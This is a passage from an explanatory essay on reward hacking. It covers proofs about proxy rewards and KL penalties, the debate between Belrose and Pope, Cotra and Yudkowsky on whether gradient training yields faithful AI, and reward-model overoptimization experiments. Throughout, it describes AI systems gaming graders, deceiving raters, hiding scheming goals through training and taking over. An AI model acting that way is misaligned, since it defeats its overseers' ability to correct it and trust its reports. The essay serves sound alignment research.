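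A proxy can be hackable even when optimizing it fully would produce the intended behaviour. Suppose the grader is mostly repaired and gives cheating 0.1 instead of 1.0. The proxy is still hackable, because cutting honest answers by one percentage point and turning ten points of other answers into cheating would raise the score by 0.002 and lower the true value by 0.01. Yet honest answers now have the highest score, so ideal optimization would make all the answers honest. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict and that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". In their example, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change by accident, but the existence of a policy that does so would count as a conflict between the rewards.

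The theorem also doesn't strictly cover a particular language model. Such a model has billions of parameters but vastly more possible contexts, so it can't represent every small variation of a given policy. This offers little reassurance, because the narrower set of policies it can represent may still contain many conflicts between the proxy and the intended objective.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical definition, under which reward hacking occurs only if optimizing a correlated proxy results in a lower true reward than the starting policy's. By this definition, the three-answer model starts reward hacking at about t = 12, when honest answers fall below 45 percent. Between t = 3.7 and t = 12, the model gets worse but is still better than when training began.

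### The geometry of overoptimization

Karwowski and colleagues explain why the true reward often rises before it falls. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible points form a solid with flat faces, and the true reward and the proxy each increase steadily in a fixed direction. The angle between those directions, measured within the space of possible policies, measures how good the proxy is. At an angle of zero, the two rewards rank all policies identically.

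An optimizer that starts inside the solid can at first move straight in the direction of the proxy. This also raises the true reward if the angle between the proxy and true reward directions is less than 90 degrees. When the optimizer reaches a face, it can only raise the proxy further by moving along that face, which may lower the true reward.

In the three-answer example, the solid is a triangle with a corner for each answer, and the angle is about 71 degrees. An optimizer that takes the steepest path first reaches the edge where there are no failures. By then, honest answers have risen from 45 to about 62 percent and cheating has risen from 5 to about 38 percent. The path then follows the edge to the corner where every answer is cheating. These figures differ from those in the table because steepest ascent and the exponential formula follow different routes, but in both, honest answers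 rise and then fall.

This picture leads to a rule for stopping early. At each stage, the designer measures how much the proxy improves per unit of distance moved, and stops when that slope falls below sin θ times the steepest possible slope, where θ is an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the rule never lets the true reward fall if θ is a valid limit and the slope keeps decreasing, as it does under steepest ascent. In the triangle, the slope along the edge is about 19 percent of the maximum. A designer who allowed for an angle of 71 degrees would use a threshold of about 95 percent and stop at the edge. A designer who was confident that the angle was at most 10 degrees would use a threshold of 17 percent and continue until every answer was cheating. The guarantee therefore requires the designer to know roughly how wrong the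 proxy is.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how often optimizing a proxy reward first raises and then lowers the true reward. They used small artificial environments, including grids and randomly generated decision problems, with randomly generated pairs of true and proxy rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of 30,400 cases. Noisy credit did not cause the falls, because the optimization used value iteration, a planning method that works from a complete description of the environment. Their stopping rule prevented every fall, but it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The 19.3 percent is evidence that the effect is common in such environments, but it is not an estimate for language models, because random rewards are a poor model of carefully designed ones.

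### Extreme errors and the KL penalty

A KL penalty is another way to limit optimization. In the three-answer example, a penalty of about 0.27 gives the best result, while one of 0.05 leaves only 14 percent of answers honest. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that whether such a penalty can work depends on how common extreme errors are.

Let the proxy reward be U = V + X, where V is the true value of an output and X is the error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds a threshold shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the threshold grows. If X is heavy-tailed and V is not, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model, but are no better than that model in true value.

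The proof constructs such a policy by shifting a little probability to extremely overrated outputs. Suppose the chance that an error exceeds x is 1/x³. Outputs with errors above 10,000 then start with a probability of one in a trillion. Producing them once in a thousand responses raises the average score by at least 10, with a KL divergence of only about 0.02. Producing outputs with errors above a million once in 100,000 responses gives the same gain with a divergence of about 0.0003. The rest of the policy's responses hardly change, so the true value stays where it was. If the chance were e⁻ˣ, both policies would have a divergence of about 10, and the construction would not work.

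If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the expected true value without limit, so the designers would get what they want from an imperfect score by optimizing harder.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found distributions close to normal. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring sequence they found in 1 percent of responses would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13. The search was not exhaustive, but the results are reasonable evidence against the catastrophic case for those models.

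Independence is much harder to defend. The three-answer scores have a maximum, so they cannot be heavy-tailed, yet the honest share still collapses because a worthless answer has the largest error. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which even an unbiased proxy fails. True quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0, and large errors, equally likely to be positive or negative, occur only when quality is between −1 and 1. An extremely high score is then almost always due to a large error, so the outputs with such scores have an average quality of zero. Kwa and colleagues suggest that dependence of some kind explains why others have observed overoptimization even though the tails look light.

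The heavy-tailed theorem proves that bad policies exist, but not that training will produce them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that in practice the proxy reward and the KL divergence would both grow, which could still allow the true value to rise. But their results show that the KL penalty cannot fully explain why training on imperfect rewards has worked as well as it has.

*Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), a study of robot control, credits earlier work with showing that a chi-squared divergence penalty offers guarantees that a KL divergence penalty cannot. Chi-squared averages the ratio of new to old probabilities rather than its logarithm, so it penalizes answers that were originally rare much more heavily. At t = 20 in the three-answer example, the KL divergence is about 2.3 and the chi-squared divergence is about 14. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated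 Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses chi-squared in a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, as part of a method that trains against a set of plausible proxies. The bound requires knowing how strongly the proxy correlates with the true reward.

### Reward errors that harm, do nothing or help

Shang and colleagues show that under policy gradient training, the effect of an error in the proxy reward depends on which outputs the model already tends to produce, whereas the theorems so far mostly treat any conflict between proxy and true reward as a danger.

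Errors in the reward are usually harmless in two situations. The first is when an output scores below the model's average despite the error. Such an output tends to lose probability, so its exact score matters little. For example, if the grader mistakenly gave failed answers 0.3 instead of 0, they would still score below average and become less likely. The second is when the affected outputs are very improbable, because they barely affect the gradient. In a simple version of the theorem, with an error of size 1 and one unit of training time, these outputs must start with a total probability below about 5 in a million to keep the trained model within 5 percentage points of the one that correct rewards would have produced. This limit shrinks exponentially as training continues.

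Some reward errors help training. Suppose a mediocre output is common at the start and the best output is rare. Policy gradient first concentrates on the mediocre output, and the rarer the best output was at the start, the longer training can stall there. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long. Giving the mediocre output an undeservedly low score prevents the stall, so the model reaches the best output sooner than it would with the correct rewards.

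Scoring a bad output above the best one is a familiar harmful error. Less obviously, giving a bad output a middling score can also be harmful. If that output is common at the start, it can slow training even though training would never converge on it.

The same analysis predicts a delay before cheating takes over in the three-answer example. Honesty is the mediocre answer here, because the grader scores it below cheating, but it starts with a much higher probability. If each answer has its own parameter and training uses exact policy gradients, the parameter for honest answers initially grows about six times as fast as the one for cheating. The honest share climbs above 95 percent before cheating starts to replace it. The stall therefore delays rare bad answers as well as rare good ones, but it doesn't change which answer wins with unlimited training.

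Shang and colleagues' proofs cover a simplified model with a single prompt, but they also trained real language models. In one experiment, each prompt came with two instructions, such as starting the response with a verb. When one instruction was much easier to follow at first, giving half credit for each sometimes led the model to learn only the easy one, while giving credit only for following both led it to learn both. In other cases, half credit worked better. They also tried to predict which of 13 reward models would produce the best language model. Ignoring errors that their theory classes as probably harmless usually improved the predictions, but the correlation with actual results stayed below 0.4. The theory's error categories help explain how training goes wrong, but they cannot yet be used to predict whether a given reward model is safe to optimize.

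### Many values compressed into one number

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader explanation, called the proxy compression hypothesis. People want many things from an answer, including truth, a suitable tone and safety, but a grader reduces them all to a single score. Very different behaviours can therefore receive the same score, as when a flawed grader gives equal marks to a valid proof and a fabricated one.

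The hypothesis has three parts. Compression creates blind spots in which the score stays high while the real value drops. Optimization pushes the model into those blind spots. When developers update the grader and the model in turn, the two may adapt to each other in ways that preserve shared blind spots.

This is a way of organizing evidence, not a theorem, and its first part is not enough to produce reward hacking. Suppose the grader in the three-answer example cannot tell honesty from cheating and gives both 1.0. Ideal optimization multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so honest answers remain nine times as common as cheating ones and approach 90 percent of the total. Equal scores become a problem when something else favours the worse behaviour. Wang and colleagues argue that models often find it easier to produce superficial signs of quality, such as length and confident formatting,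 than to reason better. This claim about models is plausible but needs separate evidence.

### How large the harm would be

None of these results predicts how much harm a real proxy would do over a real training run. Under the exponential formula, cheating becomes more likely than honesty when t exceeds the logarithm of the starting ratio of honesty to cheating, divided by the gap in their scores. In the example, this happens at ln 9 / 0.2, or about t = 11. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) includes a similar example with three outputs, in which the worst one is rare but has the highest reward, 0.64 against 0.62 for the best. By the same formula, the worst output becomes more likely than the best at about t = 160. Stopping training at t = 50 would leave the first model cheating almost every time, but would raise the share of the second model's best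 output from 49 to about 90 percent.

To apply the formula to a real system, developers would have to know which exploits exist, how likely the model is to try them and how much better they score. They would also have to convert training steps into t, but there is no fixed conversion rate because policy gradient does not follow the exponential formula.

A small error in the reward can also cause a large problem. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that should pass through an intermediate state to reach a goal worth a large reward, M. After reaching the goal, it has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the proxy mistakenly gives a reward of M/20 for being in the intermediate state, the agent gets more reward on average by staying there forever and never reaching the goal.

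Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make the strongest claim about the size of the harm. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a fixed proxy based on outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. They define a catastrophe as a result far worse than random behaviour would produce. In one of their examples, a coding agent manages an energy grid. An agent acting at random would struggle to get even one code change accepted, so serious damage requires skill. They also prove that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount both prevents catastrophe and produces valuable results. They describe most known cases of reward hacking as benign.

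The agent in their proof knows its environment and chooses the policy that maximizes the proxy. A network trained by gradient descent might not choose that policy, because it may never discover the best exploit or may learn to pursue something other than the proxy. The agent that followed an expert around the coloured spheres had learned to pursue something else.

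## What optimists and pessimists infer from exact credit

Nearly everyone in the dispute accepts the mathematics of gradients, but they disagree about how a network trained using gradients will behave. Both optimists and pessimists argue from the fact that training computes the effect of every parameter on the score.

### Direct access to the parameters

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made the best-known optimistic case in *AI is easy to control*, a 2023 essay that puts the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 percent. Its central argument, which Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, quotes at length, compares training a network with raising a child:

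1. Parents and teachers can shape a child only from outside, by example, reward and punishment.
2. Those tools are crude, yet most people take on the values of their culture and treat others reasonably well.
3. Developers can read and change every parameter of a network, and can calculate which changes would produce a desired change in behaviour.
4. They also control everything the network sees, and can reset it and repeat an experiment as often as they like.

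Belrose and Pope conclude that AI, even superhuman AI, will remain much more controllable than people are.

The mathematics does not fully support the third premise. Backpropagation calculates which changes would lower a loss. Developers want those changes only if the loss expresses what they want, and in the two-weight network with the mistyped label it did not. Direct access makes a network better than a child at following a score, but optimists still need to argue that developers can supply a good score.

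Nate Soares objected to a different part of the case in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023). He argued that having a network's parameters is far from understanding what goes on in them, and that research into networks' inner workings is slow. Pope replied in the comments that Soares had misread the essay, which used "white box" to mean that optimization works better with access to the parameters, even if the person using it doesn't know how the system works. Pope is right about what the essay claimed, but his correction makes the score matter more. Developers who don't understand a system's workings can judge it only by its behaviour, and they do so largely with the same kinds of tests and raters that produce the score.

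Byrnes suggests dropping the phrase "white box", since optimists and pessimists should agree on two facts. Anyone who trains a language model can inspect its billions of parameters and run gradient descent on them, but explaining why the model answered "apple" and not "banana" might take decades. Byrnes thinks neither fact alone should make anyone optimistic or pessimistic.

Byrnes also disputes what the child comparison shows, arguing that children turn out kind largely because evolution gave them innate drives towards compassion and fitting in, which nobody knows how to write down. Another reply, *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*, makes the similar point that a child is already wired to want things much like those its parents want, whereas an AI's makers have to choose a target for it.

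That contrast is less sharp for a language model, which starts by learning to predict enormous amounts of human writing. Belrose and Pope argue that human values are easy to learn. Soares answered that a capable AI will work out what people want, and that the hard part is getting it to care. Pope replied that their essay was about caring too. On this view, a network can easily connect values to its decisions, so an AI would become aligned before it became capable enough to destroy civilization. One commenter added that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, carried out requests as well as understanding them, and that people take such help from a stranger as some evidence of caring. It is some evidence, but a system that had only learned to please its raters would do the same on any task they could check.

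### Would training remove a hidden plan?

Belrose and Pope's most specific claim is that if an AI is secretly planning to kill people, training will dismantle the plan. They argue that the plan uses circuits that would raise the score more if they did something else. Gradient descent finds such improvements, so on their account it will reuse those circuits.

The conclusion holds for a plan that lowers the system's score, but not for one that stays dormant throughout training, because the parameters used only for that plan receive no gradient. Other pressures may still erode a dormant plan. A commenter on Soares's post cited catastrophic forgetting, in which networks lose old skills as they learn new ones, as a sign that training readily overwrites whatever the current task doesn't need.

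A plan that raises the score is a harder case for the optimists. Suppose a model has a long-term goal of its own, such as discovering all the secrets of the universe. Cotra (2022) points out, in the *Appendices* to an essay on AI takeover, that such a model has a motive to earn high reward, because it is more likely to achieve its goal if future models resemble it. The circuits that hold the plan would then help produce good work, and accurate credit would strengthen them.

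Byrnes raised a different objection, that people can keep a secret desire for years, through millions of other thoughts, without their brains necessarily overwriting it. Byrnes guesses that the brain edits desires by a much cruder method than gradient descent. Belrose asked why anyone should expect the brain's reward system to overwrite every secret desire, and how Byrnes could know that it wasn't. If Byrnes's guess is right, the example does little to weaken the claim about gradient descent, though it matters for any AI that learns as brains do.

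Whether training would produce such a plan is a separate question. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith set out a counting argument that it might. A model that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to get high reward, while a schemer, which behaves well for the sake of some later aim, could have almost any long-term goal. There are more possible schemers, so one might expect training to produce one. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* tries to debunk this reasoning. The objection is good because gradient descent doesn't pick goals at random. Its starting point and built-in tendencies make some goals much easier to reach than others. But removing one reason to expect schemers doesn't show that training avoids them. In a comment on Byrnes's post, Sam Marks, another AI safety researcher, wrote that he wasn't confident enough in the current understanding of those tendencies, or in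 how Belrose and Pope argue from them, to count their arguments as strong evidence that models won't behave well in training while hiding other goals.

### Evolution, breeding and brains

Pessimists often cite natural selection as an optimizer whose products pursue something other than its score. Pope argues that natural selection provides no evidence about AI, and his reasons go beyond the precision of gradients. Evolution shaped genomes, and genomes built brains that learn during life from their own rewards. At two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in twenty years, while evolution makes one step per generation. The brain's rewards do not measure how many descendants a person has. A person born today also learns in modern surroundings from birth. Pope therefore compares ancient and modern humans to two separate training runs, and denies that their differences show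 how a trained system behaves when its circumstances change.

This is a strong objection to treating contraception as a forecast, but it also makes the example an illustration of a faulty proxy. If the brain's rewards are the training signal, modern humans learn from a signal that used to go along with having descendants and no longer does so reliably. Pope thinks no sane developer would build a powerful learner whose objective leaves out human values and then let it run unsupervised. But developers who train on ratings or test results are training on something other than what they want.

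In Soares's version of the comparison, someone who trained squirrels to reproduce and saw them doing it well would learn little about whether smarter squirrels would invent birth control. The argument does not depend on evolution. The agent that followed an anti-expert around the coloured spheres was a neural network, and it kept doing what it had learned after that stopped earning reward. We can't estimate from either example how often this would happen in a large language model.

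Paul Christiano, who helped to develop training from human feedback, proposed animal breeding as a closer comparison in a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky. Breeders choose traits on purpose, watch the results and adjust. Christiano thought that if people had bred humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, those traits would quite likely hold across the present range of human behaviour. He thought they might hold far beyond it if careful, friendly people kept running the process.

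Breeders get tame animals without exact credit, by choosing which animals have offspring. The comparison therefore supports optimism about attentive designers more than about gradients. It also assumes that the breeder can see what matters. Breeders who selected dogs for flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe, and an AI that knows more than its trainers could have defects that are much harder to spot.

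Byrnes mainly objects that the optimistic case uses language models as evidence about all future AI. Byrnes expects the most powerful systems to learn more like brains, through reinforcement learning that continues while they work. Such a system could have an important idea just by thinking, so choosing what it sees would give developers less control than it seems to. Repeating an experiment would also be less informative, because even reading a newspaper between runs would change the system's parameters. Byrnes does not conclude that such an AI would be uncontrollable. If future training resembles that of current language models, Byrnes finds many of the optimistic and pessimistic claims plausible.

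Belrose writes that the arguments apply wherever developers update the network directly, not only to language models. Developers can include continued learning in their experiments, cut a chain of reasoning short or return the system to an earlier state. Continued learning is less stable, but Belrose expects this instability to hurt abilities as well as alignment, and asks for a specific reason to think it would hurt alignment more, in ways nobody would notice during testing.

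Developers would keep those controls, but the credit would be less exact because reinforcement learning only estimates it. The more an AI's behaviour comes from reinforcement learning, the less the precision of backpropagation supports the optimistic case.

### An exact loss need not become a goal

In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Yudkowsky accepts the precision claim but denies that fidelity follows. He writes that even hard training on an exact loss does not give an AI an internal representation of that loss that it continues to pursue in new environments. He argues that training acts on a system only through its results on the training tasks, and many different goals would lead to the same results there. Training on the loss therefore cannot select among these goals, so something else determines what the system pursues elsewhere.

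Each step of the argument is sound, and Shah and colleagues' experiments are small examples of what it describes. How alarming the conclusion is depends on where the "something else" leads. Yudkowsky expects it to lead almost anywhere, while Pope expects it to lead to human values because they are easy to learn, but exact credit supports neither expectation.

Yudkowsky and Soares add an argument about engineering in *Why does gradient descent matter?*, an online answer accompanying their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that AI experts know a great deal about the code that adjusts the parameters and very little about what the adjusted parameters do. When people demand a new ability from an AI, they get "a mostly-working answer stumbled over by a simple optimizer", which no engineer chose on purpose. Yudkowsky and Soares call the process trial and error. That description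 fits reinforcement learning better than pre-training, in which backpropagation computes the direction of every change. Their main point still holds, because an engineer can know the direction of each change without knowing how the finished network works.

Soares gives an example of an AI that learns what it was trained to do and still behaves unexpectedly. Suppose developers trained an AI to think like the mathematician John von Neumann, using a record of his thoughts in many situations. The AI might copy his patterns of thought perfectly, then apply them to its own position. It might observe that it is not human and that strangers want to use it for their own purposes, and decide to work out what it wants before helping them. Von Neumann was never in that position, so developers could not have used a record of his thoughts to score the AI's response to it. The example is a conjecture about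 a future system, but it doesn't require any error in the training data or the gradient.

### Playing to the grader

Cotra starts from the opposite expectation, that training will find what scores highest. Her main essay, published in 2022 as *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, describes a hypothetical model called Alex. A company called Magma trains Alex on many kinds of difficult tasks, using human feedback and automatic rewards. The argument for the first stage of the story has three premises:

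1. Alex comes to understand that people are training it, how they score it and what mistakes they tend to make.
2. Some of those mistakes reward deception. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would probably have earned more by hiding a discovery that the Earth goes round the Sun.
3. Training pushes Alex towards whatever behaviour earns the most reward.

Cotra concludes that Alex would learn to "play the training game", meaning that it would make its behaviour look as desirable as possible to Magma and knowingly disregard Magma's intentions whenever that earned more reward.

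She argues that the obvious fixes would change how Alex plays the game but would not stop it from playing. If Magma hired better-informed raters, Alex could act as if the best raters Magma could plausibly employ were always watching, and exploit only the mistakes that they would make too. If Magma set traps and punished cheating, Alex would learn to estimate when it was in a trap. At best, honesty would do as well in training as playing the game, and only if Alex never met a case where it could tell that dishonesty would do better.

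Exact credit, if anything, strengthens this argument. Someone who expects Alex to be honest, even though raters sometimes reward dishonesty, expects gradient descent to miss a higher score in a way that conveniently leaves Alex honest. Cotra says she would change her mind if researchers showed that a model can recognize red, rewarded it for approaching red objects, correctly predicted that it would approach purple ones instead, and repeated such successes in many other areas. That would show that they understood how gradient descent falls short.

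Marks uses similar reasoning against the hope that networks find human values easy to learn. If the score systematically rewards looking good over being good, built-in tendencies towards good values will not be enough unless developers stop training early. Marks thinks these tendencies do matter when the score rewards both equally. Suppose that, throughout training, someone pressed a thumbs-up button exactly when they were happy. A model that knows about the button could come to value either the happiness or the button press. Marks doubts that the model's built-in tendencies clearly favour happiness, since both ideas are simple for a model that knows enough about the world.

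The third premise in Cotra's argument is the weakest. Shang and colleagues proved that very improbable responses barely affect a policy gradient, even when the gradient is exact. A model that almost never tries to deceive its raters could therefore stay honest for a long time, even though deception would increase its reward.

Cotra considers the related possibility that Alex might acquire an aversion to clever tricks early on, while it is still clumsy enough for raters to catch, much as children learn not to steal and usually keep the habit as adults. She doubts that the aversion would survive consistent and significant rewards for deception. She also says that Alex might already understand reward from its pre-training, and so could begin to maximize it almost at once. Her first reply depends on Alex sometimes deceiving, because training cannot reward what a model never tries. In her second,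 she explains how deception might start, but not how likely that is.

### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner challenges the idea that reinforcement learning produces an AI that wants reward. Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing its task to completing the task without reward. If the task is to eat pizza, a reward optimizer would give up the pizza to get the reward.

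The argument follows from the policy-gradient formula, in which reward is a number that multiplies an update. The update strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. Those computations might concern pizza, a person's approval or the wording of a test, and they need not represent the reward. An agent can therefore earn a lot of reward without coming to value it.

In 2023 Turner added a note that the essay addresses model-free policy gradients, which adjust an agent's behaviour without giving it a model of the world to plan with. The writer Gwern Branwen disagrees about how much of reinforcement learning the argument covers. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports Gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The clearest case is an agent that plans by searching for the actions with the highest predicted reward, because reward is then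 part of how it decides.

Cotra and Turner disagree less than they seem to. Cotra has explained that her claim is about strategy, and that training would favour models that work out what scores highest and do it, whether they value reward or something else that reward helps them get. Turner's claim is about what the model values. For example, a coding model might write the expected test results into its program instead of solving the problem. It would have found an unintended way to score, as Cotra would predict, but it may care only about passing tests, which is compatible with Turner's view.

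Turner has since revised part of the argument. The 2022 version relied on the assumption that an agent would not learn about reward early enough for training to reinforce pursuing it. Language models, however, learn what reward is before reinforcement learning begins, and their training text includes many stories about clever AIs that pursue it. Turner now considers reward optimizers more likely, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce one.

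Cotra's forecast of a takeover does not depend on which motives Alex ends up with. She argues that if Alex ended up with a jumble of other motives, most of them would still be better served if humans no longer had control. This part of her argument does not depend on how precise the training is.

### Two kinds of pessimism

In his argument about exact losses, Yudkowsky predicts that an AI will fail to pursue the training objective, while Cotra predicts that it will pursue the objective too well. *A List of Lethalities* contains both worries, since it also warns that human raters make systematic errors and that an AI which perfectly maximized their ratings would kill them. But an AI with an unrelated goal has no direct reason to exploit its raters' mistakes, and an AI that does exploit them has learned the training objective fairly closely.

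More accurate credit does little to correct unrelated goals until developers find training tasks on which those goals and the intended one lead to different behaviour. It makes playing to the grader worse, because training reproduces the raters' errors as accurately as their good judgements. Training with a noisier method might never pick up some of those errors.

A remedy for one failure can also encourage the other. Cotra cites an experiment in which an agent learned to collect a gem that was always yellow. When later given a choice, the agent went for yellow objects instead of gems. Varying the colour during training would probably have helped. But Alex might respond to more varied training by getting better at playing the game, because asking how to get the most reward works better than fixed habits when every task is unfamiliar. A narrow set of tasks on which simple honesty always earned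 the most reward might be safer in this respect, though Cotra thinks it would be hard to construct.

Both worries apply to a model that has its own long-term goal and does what the grader rewards in order to reach it. Its training score could match that of a faithful model, so the gradient would not distinguish between them. Rohin Shah, one of the researchers behind *Goal Misgeneralization*, played down this possibility in a June 2026 interview. Shah said that developers were then running reinforcement learning on tasks that lasted a week at most, so the natural prediction was that models would learn to pursue short-term reward and not develop the ambitious long-term goals that lead to power-seeking.

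Other recent writing also focuses more on models trying to satisfy the grader. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report from the institute that Yudkowsky founded, Rogero (2026) argues that successful cheating during training reinforces the habit and that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways, but acknowledges mixed results on whether they cheat more often. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that try to appear successful, driven by various motives that performed well in training. It does not attribute coherent misaligned goals or intentional sabotage to them.

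*OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* (2026) is more hopeful about the remedy. It accepts that reinforcement learning can teach models to pursue reward on individual training examples, whatever the developers intended, but proposes giving a model robust values before reinforcement learning begins. Like Pope's case, this depends on the model acquiring good values first. It also has to answer Marks's objection that repeatedly rewarding something else may eventually weaken those values.

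### The points in dispute

Much depends on how good a score developers can make. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* gives a general reason to doubt that they can make a good one. Reward functions, including those learned from people, often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will lead to it, so their mistaken beliefs end up in the score. Cotra expects graders to do well in mathematics and physics, where a proof or a demonstration can settle a question with little effort, but much less well in policy or economics, where people often find bad arguments persuasive. Byrnes is open to the idea that a reward model captures adults' preferences well, but wants optimists to argue for it directly, without appealing to the simplicity of innate human drives.

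Optimists and pessimists disagree about which lesson training favours when several fit the score equally well. Pope's rule of thumb is that training a model to do something in one circumstance mainly makes similar actions more likely in similar circumstances. Pope also thinks that a model's values depend much more on its data than on the choice of optimizer. The rule of thumb is reasonable, but it doesn't specify what counts as similar. A task that nobody will check may resemble the checked tasks in subject, but the lack of checking is the difference that matters if the model has learned to please raters. Only experiments can show whether the subject or the checking has more effect on the model's behaviour.

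Optimists also rely on developers noticing errors in time to correct them. Soares replies that first scientific theories usually fail under new conditions, as Newton's mechanics did at high energies, and that people might not get a second attempt with an AI that could overpower them. Marks warns that trouble could appear suddenly, because training can reward a model for tricking its overseers only once it can trick them. In 2022, Cotra thought that models lacked the creativity and awareness to play the training game. She compared learning from them, in a deliberate exaggeration, to aliens experimenting on mice to find out whether an approaching human spaceship was dangerous. Today's models know far more about their own training, so experiments on them are better evidence than she could have had.

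Good results on current models might not carry over to systems whose work people cannot evaluate. Marks shares the optimism about language models that are not much smarter than the smartest humans, but worries about systems far beyond that level. Pope lists eight alignment techniques and eleven advances in AI capability, such as better optimizers and more efficient use of memory, and expects no pair of them to conflict catastrophically. That is reasonable for those advances, which mostly changed how developers build and train models, but it is less useful for predicting what happens when raters can no longer follow a model's work.

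Belrose and Pope answer that each generation of controllable AI can help people control the next. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, wrote in the comments on Byrnes's post that this works if each generation can ensure that the next is aligned in a fairly strong sense. In Greenblatt's view, it does not clearly work if the most people can do is use monitoring and other safeguards to get useful labour from an AI without a catastrophe. Greenblatt's counterexample is a 
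succession of AIs, all deceptive and smarter than humans, that turn against humanity once their tasks become extremely hard for people to oversee.

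## Experiments that vary how hard or how precisely a flawed reward is optimized

To test whether following a flawed reward more precisely leads to worse behaviour, experimenters have to separate three quantities that usually change together. Optimization pressure is how hard a process pushes the score up, for example through more training or a more capable agent. Precision is how closely each update follows the true gradient of the score. Distance is how far the model's outputs have moved from those of the starting model, usually measured by KL divergence. A more precise method tends to raise the score faster and move the outputs further in the same number of steps, so a worse result after equal training doesn't prove that precision caused the harm.

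Researchers have measured the effects of pressure much more carefully than those of precision.

### A reward model in place of people

Measuring overoptimization requires the true value of many answers, and human ratings are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true values. They trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the gold model's judgements between pairs of answers. They then optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

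They optimized the proxy with either PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, or best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers from the language model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n changes no parameters and calculates no gradient, so it assigns no credit to anything inside the model.

Under both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. The best-of-n result means that overoptimization doesn't require credit assignment. The three-answer model, which initially cheats only 5 percent of the time, shows how this can happen. If the flawed grader picks the best of 4 answers, it picks an honest one about 75 percent of the time. This falls to 49 percent with 14 answers and 5 percent with 60, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a cheating answer.

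Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to each method. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence and R for the gain in gold score over the starting model:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

PPO: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α mostly sets how fast the gold score improves at first, and β sets how quickly the improvement fades and reverses. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, and the gain is gone by twice that distance. With PPO, the gain lasts until about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial and error, and the one for PPO cannot hold near the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. But they chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

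### What moved the peak

A larger proxy reward model raised the peak. For PPO, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every proxy size, while β fell steadily as the proxy grew. Enlarging the proxy therefore had little effect on the early gains but reduced the later losses.

In tests with a proxy of 12 million parameters, training on more comparisons also raised gold scores and reduced overoptimization, once there were more than about 2,000. Below that number, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices hardly better than chance. Four times as many comparisons helped substantially, whereas going over the same comparisons four times made no difference, so the improvement came from more information about the objective rather than extra training.

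A language model with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than a smaller one and so gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. The gap between its proxy and gold scores was also almost the same. Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes.

KL divergence was a poor measure for comparing the methods. PPO needed far more of it than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to damage it. Some changes to a model increase KL divergence without affecting the reward, while a small, well-aimed change can affect the reward a great deal. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score. PPO had a wider gap between the scores at first and then reached a somewhat higher gold peak. This comparison does not isolate the effect of precise credit assignment, because the methods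 differ in nearly everything else. Still, PPO, which assigns credit to every parameter, and best-of-n, which assigns none, reached fairly similar gold scores at the same proxy score.

For a given distance from the starting model, a KL penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score. Its effect on the gold score was much like that of stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

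They also used the PPO curve to estimate the benefit of collecting fresh judgements during training. If developers cover the same distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, the formula adds βd log k to the gold score. At the original peak, four rounds would more than double the gain. This result is predicted rather than measured, and it assumes that α and β stay the same in every round.

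The design's main weakness is that the gold model is a neural network from the same family as the proxies, so it may share errors with them that people would notice. The experiment also leaves out any difference between the judgements people give and what they want, as when people approve of a robot hand that only appears to grasp an object.

### How much optimization the data can support

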